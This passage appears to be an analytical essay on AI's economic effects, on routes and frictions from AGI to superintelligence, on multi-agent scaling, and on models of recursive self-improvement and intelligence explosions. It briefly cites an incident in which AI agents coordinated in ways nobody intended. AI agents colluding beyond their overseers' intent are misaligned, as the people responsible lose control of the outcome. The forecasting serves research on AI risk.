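The economic evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). If that pace held, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. The figure counts firms that use AI at all, so it does not measure how much work AI does for them.

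Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with little visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain rose from 1% to 5% would count the same in both years. Still, if agents were quickly making businesses more profitable, more firms would probably have reported an effect.

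Software should be one of the easiest places for AI to have an effect, since models write code well and releasing a program costs almost nothing. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build and check that it works, and users have limited attention.

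The wider economy was also calm in early 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

All this evidence comes from systems that do not meet the stricter definitions of AGI, so it can't show what would happen if AI could do most people's jobs.

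### When labour can be copied

The argument for a larger change starts from the fact that firms can build more machines but not more workers. In a standard model of the economy, output is Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. Doubling K again brings another 26% at twice the cost, so investment alone can't keep growth high.

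An AI that can do any job changes this, because its owner can copy it onto more computers. People can then accumulate labour as they accumulate machines, and doubling both capital and labour doubles output. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu add that a larger AI workforce would also do more research, which makes every worker more productive. They ask whether growth could accelerate about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year.

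Suppose the chips, power and tools for one AI worker cost $30,000, and the worker produces $60,000 of output a year. If its owner reinvests a quarter of that output, the $15,000 pays for half of another AI worker each year. If a fifth of the AI workers wear out each year, their number still grows by 30% a year and is more than ten times larger after nine years. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If an AI worker cost $75,000, the same $15,000 would only replace the ones that wore out, and growth would stop.

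The main objection is that some tasks will hold back the rest. If AI does half of the tasks needed to make everything, at no cost, and all the workers move to the other half, output can double, but it can't rise any further until AI takes over more tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output can rise tenfold, and if it does 99%, a hundredfold. The last tasks left to people probably include physical work and jobs that the law reserves for humans. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth.

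Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

Bottlenecks might not protect workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages can keep rising. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they can fall before then if automation outpaces investment. A shortage of something in fixed supply, such as land, can limit growth and make the fall in wages worse.

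Both arguments use a demanding definition of AGI. Korinek and Suh define it as AI that can do every task a person can, whereas more common definitions leave out physical work. An AGI that met only those definitions would run into the bottlenecks. It could still make the economy several times larger, but growth would slow once people were doing only the tasks AI could not.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will always have new tasks, and that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* questions whether this future is "normal". When machines replaced muscle power in the Industrial Revolution, people turned to brain work, and it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines took over that too. On this view, Narayanan's gradual path might still lead, within a few decades, to AI that can do much of what people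 do now.

### Cheap cognitive work

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could cause major change even if it never becomes much more capable than it is today. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, because each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third. At a fourfold annual drop, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight, and just under $1,000 in ten. The lowest price for reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023.

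Within a decade, almost anyone could then afford work that only a few large companies can pay for today. Genewein and colleagues' examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafting fixes for them. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with mechanical industrialization.

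A firm that trained one good AI specialist could run thousands of copies, because each copy keeps what the original has learned. This weakens the argument that AI must learn separately inside each organisation, though rival firms may refuse to share what their AI systems have learned.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several ways the savings could shrink. Tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks, newer models might need much more computing power, and attackers and defenders in cybersecurity might spend whatever they save on competing with each other.

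They also doubt that AGI would transform society in a single step, and think a series of transformative changes is more likely, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the single step, but they expect society to have decades to adjust. If the breakthroughs came quickly, each change could arrive before society had adapted to the previous one. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies, because AI, unlike electricity, might make itself cheaper and design its own successor.

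### What the slow pace settles

Altman's first claim is right about the AI of 2026, if that counts as AGI. It is much less certain for an AI that could do nearly all human work, because the growth models allow for enormous change and history has no comparable technology. Even then, Altman could still be right about a couple of quiet years, since firms would need time to build the computers and hand over the work.

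Slow economic change would not make the systems safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, they explain that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They think society can protect itself by investing in defences. Thompson, whom they were answering, consistently holds both that they are right about jobs and that cyberattacks and biological weapons are far more worrying.

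## What lies between AGI and superintelligence?

Altman's second claim was that a long period of continued development separates AGI from superintelligence. Its length depends on what has to change along the way. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence and seven frictions that could slow or stop progress. They define AGI as matching one median person and superintelligence as outperforming an entire research field, which leaves a very large gap. They also assume that people will solve the safety problems well enough for progress to continue, which they warn is a significant assumption.

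### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Developers have all of an AI's code, so they can run the same AI on any computer that is powerful enough, whereas nobody can copy the brain that a person's mind depends on. Genewein and colleagues argue that this gives AI several advantages, all of which grow as computers improve.

The most obvious advantage an AI can have over a person is speed. Current language models can read several books in seconds. With more computing power, an AI can think faster, either because each step takes less time or because it follows many lines of thought at once. An AI's working memory, the material it can keep in view while it works, can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet.

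An AI can also move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps without stopping. Unlike a human worker, it can be copied exactly, including everything it remembers. Its owner can then restore a backup after a mistake, start a thousand specialists when work piles up, and pause them when the work is done.

The copies can then share what they learn. A language model learns when training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. If identical copies practise on different problems, their developers can average the adjustments and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from the others' practice. People have to put a lesson into words, which loses much of it. Sharing has limits for AI too, because a system can't always learn to make its own decisions from recordings of somebody else's.

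Faster computers would help people much less than digital minds, because people would still read and think at the same speed. Digital minds also have drawbacks. Brains may use a more energy-efficient kind of computation. Neil Lawrence argues in *The Atomic Human* that people form deep and compact ideas about the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that constraint might never need such ideas. Experiments on living things would also still take time, because faster computers don't make cells grow faster.

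### Four routes

Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, produced most of the past decade's progress. It is the only route with a record that researchers can extrapolate, because performance has often improved along a predictable curve as all three grew together. If that curve continued far enough past human level, scaling alone might produce superintelligence.

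The main uncertainty is how much ability each increase in scale adds. The philosopher Toby Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. Developers have already made one increase of that size. If effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, another would take six years. Ord also argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which summarises his essays, that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, scales much worse than the earlier stage of training on text. But error is only a rough guide to ability. The first halving accompanied much of the progress from programs that wrote barely coherent paragraphs to models that hold long conversations, so a second could matter a great deal.

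Extra computing power also does little to solve a problem with too many possibilities to search. Chess programs became superhuman by getting better at choosing which lines of play to examine, which took new ideas as well as faster machines.

New paradigms are a second route. Today's developers train a large neural network mainly to predict text, refine it with further training, and then freeze its parameters, so the network itself stops learning once people start to use it. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this recipe needs additions to reach AGI, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Many researchers are already working on these additions. A paradigm shift would be more drastic, such as an entirely new kind of network or chips that work more like neurons. It might greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs, or remove a limit that scaling can't overcome.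 Nobody can predict when such a discovery will happen, so this route might open next year or not for decades.

Many AGIs could also form a group that outperforms any single member, as a research institute solves problems that no single scientist could. The group could split a problem into parts and give them to specialists working at the same time. Its owner might manage it centrally. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only so many people, but an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Or the AGIs might trade with each other in a market, where prices would guide the work and nobody would design the result. Researchers understand little about how large groups of AI systems behave, so the main uncertainty is which tasks such groups would do much better than their members.

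The remaining route is recursive self-improvement. It might make the transition from AGI to superintelligence very short, or it might stall early, and there is no precedent to judge by.

Progress on one route can help the others. For instance, a better algorithm lets a company train a larger model and run more copies of its existing one.

### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues don't know which of these frictions would merely slow progress and which could halt it for years.

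| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models need good new text faster than people write it | Simulations, AI-generated data, practice by trial and error, methods that need less data |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips, energy and building sites can't keep growing at the current rate | Income from AI, more efficient hardware and algorithms, large construction programmes |
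| Limits of the neural paradigm | Large neural networks might never reach AGI | Gradual additions to today's methods, or a new paradigm that AI helps to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more people, experiments and computing power than the last | AI researchers that are cheap to run and choose experiments well |
| Abstraction barrier | AI that learned from human concepts might be unable to form new ones | Learning directly from the world; large groups of AGIs |
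| Evaluation problem | Nobody can quickly measure general ability above human level, so improvement may stall or go astray | AI that writes tests and helps people judge results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger could lead governments to cap progress | Competition between companies and between countries |

The frictions affect some routes more than others. A shortage of text mostly hurts scaling, because a company that already has an AGI needs only computers and energy to run more copies of it.

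The growing difficulty of research matters less if AI can do the research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company with AI researchers could run 18 times as many within hours by moving computers from other work. If it had no computers to spare and its budget stayed flat, it would have to wait about two years, assuming that the cost of running a given AI continued to fall fourfold a year. The AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

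The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Suppose somebody trained a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but the text contained only what people knew before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would develop general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and the other ideas Einstein built on. Today's systems might be similarly unable to get beyond human concepts. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't settle this, since a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. The barrier would limit only what each system can think of, so a large group of systems might still outperform human organisations through speed and numbers.

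Deliberate slowdown differs from the other frictions because people would choose it. Rivalry between countries could prevent it, but that would not be a good thing if there were good reasons to slow down.

Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that progress would stop at exactly human level, since several frictions would have to become hard barriers at about the same point. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to plateau before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They don't assume an intelligence explosion, in which each round of self-improvement comes faster than the last. They add that superintelligence within a decade or two is hard to dismiss. Twenty years would fit Altman's "long continuation", but their reasoning also allows for a much shorter period.

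### How many copies could there be?

Forming a group probably requires the least invention of the four routes, because an AGI's owner can add members by running more copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the number of copies that could be run would grow by multiplying three trends. Two are the gains in hardware (about 1.5 times a year) and algorithms (about three times a year) that are making AI tasks cheaper. The third is spending on computing hardware, which has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade.

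Together these multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. The hardware and spending trends alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The threefold figure for algorithms is less certain. It is based on the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program, and a newer estimate for modern models is about sixfold.

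Suppose the first AGI is so expensive that its owner can run only 100 copies at once, and that all later growth in effective compute goes into running more copies of the same system. The table shows how many copies the owner could run under three assumed growth rates. Genewein and colleagues take the highest rate from an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of how fast the population of AIs could grow.

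| Assumption | Growth a year | Copies after two years | Copies after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware stays flat | 4 times | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 10,000 | 1 million |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate | 25 times | 62,500 | 39 million |

If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run 10 billion copies, more than the number of people alive.

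Small errors in the trends compound into large differences. If each year hardware improved by a factor of 1.4, spending doubled, and algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5, effective compute would grow sevenfold a year. After four years it would be about 2,400 times larger, compared with about 16,000 times at the unrounded rate of 11.25 times a year.

Spending growth is probably the hardest trend to sustain. At 2.5 times a year, spending rises 39-fold in four years, so a company that spent $50 billion on hardware this year would have to spend almost $2 trillion four years from now. It could do that only if AI earned enormous sums or investors were confident that it would. Some of the extra computing power might also go to waste, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

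The owner might also have better uses for the computers than running more copies, such as experiments, simulations, or training the next model. That model may be larger and so need more computing power to run. The three trends therefore give the maximum number of copies the owner could run, and the owner may choose to run far fewer.

The length of task that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially, but Ord suggests in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost of completing those tasks may be growing even faster. If an AGI could match a skilled person only by using huge amounts of computing power on each problem, its owner could afford to run only a few copies at that level. The same system might then be an AGI for a few important problems and a much weaker assistant for everything else.

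### Would a million copies still be AGI?

Suppose none of this gets in the way and a company runs a million copies of an AGI, each no more able than a person. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions of copies, each running far faster than the original, would together amount to superintelligence. Such a group would also fit Bostrom's description of a collective superintelligence.

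A rough calculation supports them. Their definition of superintelligence allows one year for work that would take the experts ten. If there are 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work. A million copies, each as productive per hour as one expert, would finish it in under four months at human working hours, or in about a month if they never stopped.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people overlook these collective advantages because they imagine AGI as a very smart assistant for each person. He expects firms staffed entirely by AI to grow and improve at unprecedented speed, because AIs can be copied and merged, while human firms struggle to hire and train people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI trained to imitate people might not stay at human level. Such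 an AI learns from nearly everything people have written, so it knows more than any one person, and they think it might surpass human ability just by replicating itself.

But a million copies would have to work together to count as a superintelligence. AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of their models, mostly for separate users, and nobody calls those copies a superintelligence.

What the copies could do together also depends on which humans they match. A million median adults with no training in chemistry could not do the work of a chemistry department. A million copies of a system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter would be much more capable. Even a weaker AGI would probably know a great deal of chemistry, since current models do, but if its abilities were uneven, every copy could have the same gap.

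#### Identical copies

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting more copies may add little. Under a standard statistical formula, N judges are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones if the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, a hundred about nine, and a million about ten.

Researchers have begun to measure how much adding copies improves a team of AI agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law that estimates from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Under this law, a team may reach a ceiling beyond which more agents add nothing, or it may keep gaining as it grows. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns for both identical and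 varied agents, though varied teams took longer to stop improving. It also found that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped.

This objection is strong when the copies all answer one question and then vote or debate, as they did in the diversity study. It is weaker when they divide the work. If each copy translates a different chapter of a book, it hardly matters that they would all translate a given chapter the same way. But they might all misread the same idiom, and a copy checking the others' work would probably miss the mistake too.

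#### Coordination costs

Copies that divide work have to communicate, and their messages leave things out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams whose agents never consulted each other amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work.

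Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. An AGI would do well at most tasks alone, so adding more AGIs might make results worse on those tasks. But a superintelligence has to solve problems that defeat any single expert, and one AGI would mostly fail at those, which puts them below the threshold. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explained less than 40% of the variation in results.

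Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agents equal computing budgets, so each member of a team had less to work with. That is the right test for someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget. It is less informative about the case of a million copies, where an owner whose computing power grows tenfold a year can give every new copy a full share.

Smaller experiments also show that larger teams aren't always better. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents built on the same model work in sequence, and found that adding agents did not steadily improve performance. They attributed this mostly to coordination overhead. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents with a memory that lasted from task to task. Larger teams generally did better, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the team of five overtook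 the team of seven after about the fifth task.

*Superminds Test* (2026) examined the largest group of agents, the population of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. It found that the group did not outperform individual leading models on complex reasoning and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts got no reply. This is good evidence that numbers alone do not produce collective intelligence, but weak evidence about organised groups, since nobody had given MoltBook's agents a common project or managers. Agents do coordinate when they share a goal, and Genewein and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents doing so in ways that nobody intended.

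#### Tasks that cannot be split

Some work has to happen in order. Suppose a project takes people ten years, and a tenth of it consists of steps that each depend on the one before. A million copies could finish everything else almost at once, but those steps would still take a year, which only just meets Genewein and colleagues' time limit for superintelligence. If the steps made up a fifth of the project, they would take two years, and the copies would miss the limit. Copies that thought faster than people could shorten steps that consist of thinking, but not a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years.

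I think a million well-organised copies of an expert-level AI would be superintelligent at work that divides easily, such as searching software for flaws or testing thousands of possible proofs. They might be no better than a good human team at planning a single long chain of decisions. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires superiority at virtually any task, so such a group could fall short of it and still outperform every human organisation in several important fields. It is unclear how many, because the evidence comes mostly from small teams of systems well below expert level.

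### How long is the continuation?

Altman did not say whether he was measuring the distance to superintelligence from one AGI system or from all the copies its owner can run. If he meant one system, the continuation could easily be long, because that system would have to improve until it outperformed whole organisations on its own, and most of the frictions in the table could delay that improvement.

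If many copies of an AGI can together count as a superintelligence, the time between AGI and superintelligence depends mainly on how many copies the owner can run when AGI arrives and how well they work together. If the number grows tenfold each year, an owner who starts with 100 copies needs four years to reach a million, and one who starts with 10,000 needs two. The owner might start with far more, since the computers that trained the AGI can run it once training ends. The copies could then be ready almost immediately, and any delay would come from learning to organise them.

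Altman later defined superintelligence as a system that would run a country, a large company or a major laboratory better than any person could. This doesn't settle whether the system is one copy of a model or many copies working together. A million copies might run a laboratory better than any human director even if no single copy could. A company could then truthfully announce that its best model was years away from superintelligence while already running a group of copies that no human organisation could match.

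## How fast could AI improve itself, and from what point?

A company that could run a million copies of an AGI would probably put some of them to work on AI research. Those copies might build a stronger model much sooner than people could. Altman's "long continuation" therefore depends heavily on how fast AI could improve itself.

The idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

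Good assumed that each improvement would lead to another of similar size. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that an explosion requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose instead that the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, the successor builds one 5% better, and the gains keep halving. The machines would keep improving, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

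In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the ratio of optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, to recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every improvement adds to the optimisation power, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Economists and AI researchers have since turned this ratio into equations with terms they can try to measure.

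### What would set it off

An AI that could do nothing except AI research would be enough for self-improvement, even if it were less able than Good's machine. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start with AI that can handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system.

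AI could become able to automate AI research before, when or after AGI arrives, depending on how AGI is defined. A system that only matched the median adult would count as AGI under some definitions but would be unable to automate AI research. Under the OpenAI Charter's definition, AGI and automated AI research would probably arrive at about the same time, unless AI's uneven abilities let it take over AI research first.

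Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work. This research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. The companies also know their own work best and have the most data on it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

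Chan and colleagues also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a run of up to eight hours at a set of AI research tasks. That works out to about 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

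That estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. If it had to think a hundred times as long about each problem, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which is still a much larger workforce than any AI company has now.

People also use the term recursive self-improvement in different ways, as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). Some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities into the building of better models. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Ord includes cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. A company can therefore truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun when nothing like an explosion is under way.

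### The condition for an explosion

Eth, Davidson and several later authors use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software. If A doubles, a company can get the same results from half the computing power. Let R be research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. Then

(dA/dt) / A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If a fixed number of people do the research, progress slows as the software improves.

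Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, the new researchers can't keep up with the growing difficulty of the work, and progress slows.

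Each doubling of the software level, A, takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings multiply A about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 19 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 3.3 years |
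| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 5 days | 1.1 years |

When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 14 months, and when r is 1.2, they would fit into a little over three years. The equation predicts infinitely good software by a definite date, which is impossible because any computation needs some minimum number of steps, chips can run only so fast, and researchers have to solve some problems one after another. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold for a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

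For these reasons r must eventually fall below 1. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to produce an S-shaped curve, with fast growth followed by a plateau. The plateau could be close to today's level or far above it, so the total gain could still be very large.

An r below 1 would not rule out a sudden jump either. Suppose automation multiplied research effort tenfold on the day it arrived. With λ at 1, the first doubling would take 12 days instead of four months, and all ten would take about ten months even if r were 0.8. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), therefore model the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software as well as the feedback.

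### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

Averaged over the three subfields, the central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

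The 17-month figure depends on a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. That is odd, because people working on the same problems at the same time usually duplicate some effort. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly.

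The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r with a fixed stock of chips would be lower. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and counting these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting people who published papers, a crude measure for companies that publish little.

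The papers provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues, and Davidson is also one of Chan's co-authors.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) adds a condition to the simple model, which treats better software as a larger workforce. That makes sense if the improvement only makes AI cheaper to run, but more copies don't help with tasks that no copy can do. The paper therefore separates efficiency returns, which come from running more AI researchers, from capability returns, which come from shrinking the share of research that only people can do. In its model, the smaller of the two determines whether an explosion happens. If efficiency alone gave an r of 1.5 but capability alone gave 0.7, the relevant figure would be 0.7, and progress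 would slow down. The historical estimates mostly track how much computing power training needs, so they provide little evidence about the human-only share.

### Can a company's computers keep up?

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million new researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. If a fifth of a project's time went on experiments that nobody could shorten, doing the rest of the work instantly would make the project only five times as fast.

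Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this objection works only if computing power and research labour are complements, meaning that a large amount of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. They tried to estimate whether they are from companies' past choices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The answer depends largely on how big a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, better software lets the same chips run more of them. If each experiment must instead use a fixed share of the computing power of the largest training run, such as 1%, experiments grow as the training run grows. Better software makes both more efficient, but a company that uses the gain to train a stronger model also needs larger experiments, so it can run no more of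 them than before. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion in this second case, but they don't know which case is closer to the truth.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both might keep getting faster. AI researchers could also shift to work that needs less computing power, or get better at choosing experiments. These replies are plausible, but no one has tested them with a workforce that grows much faster than its computing power.

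Training a new model also takes time, currently three months or more. In the table's r = 2 row, the tenth doubling lasts five days, which is too short for such a run. A company could keep improving an existing model instead, or train smaller ones, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Another difficulty is that some algorithms work well only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress in basic training had been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. If this difference is inherent to the algorithms, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually find algorithms that needed more computing power than they had. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may instead have looked for large-scale algorithms because they expected to have larger computers. If so,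 AI researchers who knew that their chips were fixed might look for algorithms suited to those chips.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on implausible assumptions about growth. He thinks the claim that growth will accelerate for a long time is extraordinary and needs much more evidence than they give. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that scarce resources and slow steps limit overall progress, and that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only steady gains in ability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect similar limits.

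The model's β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Someone who accepts the model but rejects the explosion has to argue that r is lower than the central estimates or will soon fall. The intervals around those estimates are wide enough to make that plausible, so Thorstad's complaint about the evidence still has force.

His point about steady gains is partly right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so ten doublings of software would add only about 45. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

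But steady gains can still come quickly. The leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so 45 points is about three years of progress at that pace. According to the table, a company would make that gain in about 13 months if r were 2, about two years if r were 1.2, and more than eight years if r were 0.8. The last of these is slower than today's pace, but today companies also keep adding chips. No one knows how many points separate AGI from superintelligence, so even an accurate value of r would not be enough to predict when superintelligence would arrive.

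### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) models the whole sequence and has five milestones.

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The AI can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
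| Superhuman AI researcher | The AI can do all AI research, and chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

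The project's charts use "AGI" to mean AI that matches the top experts, so in this sequence AI has taken over all AI research before AGI arrives. Its bar for superintelligence is lower than Genewein and colleagues' because it compares the AI with individual people instead of organisations of experts.

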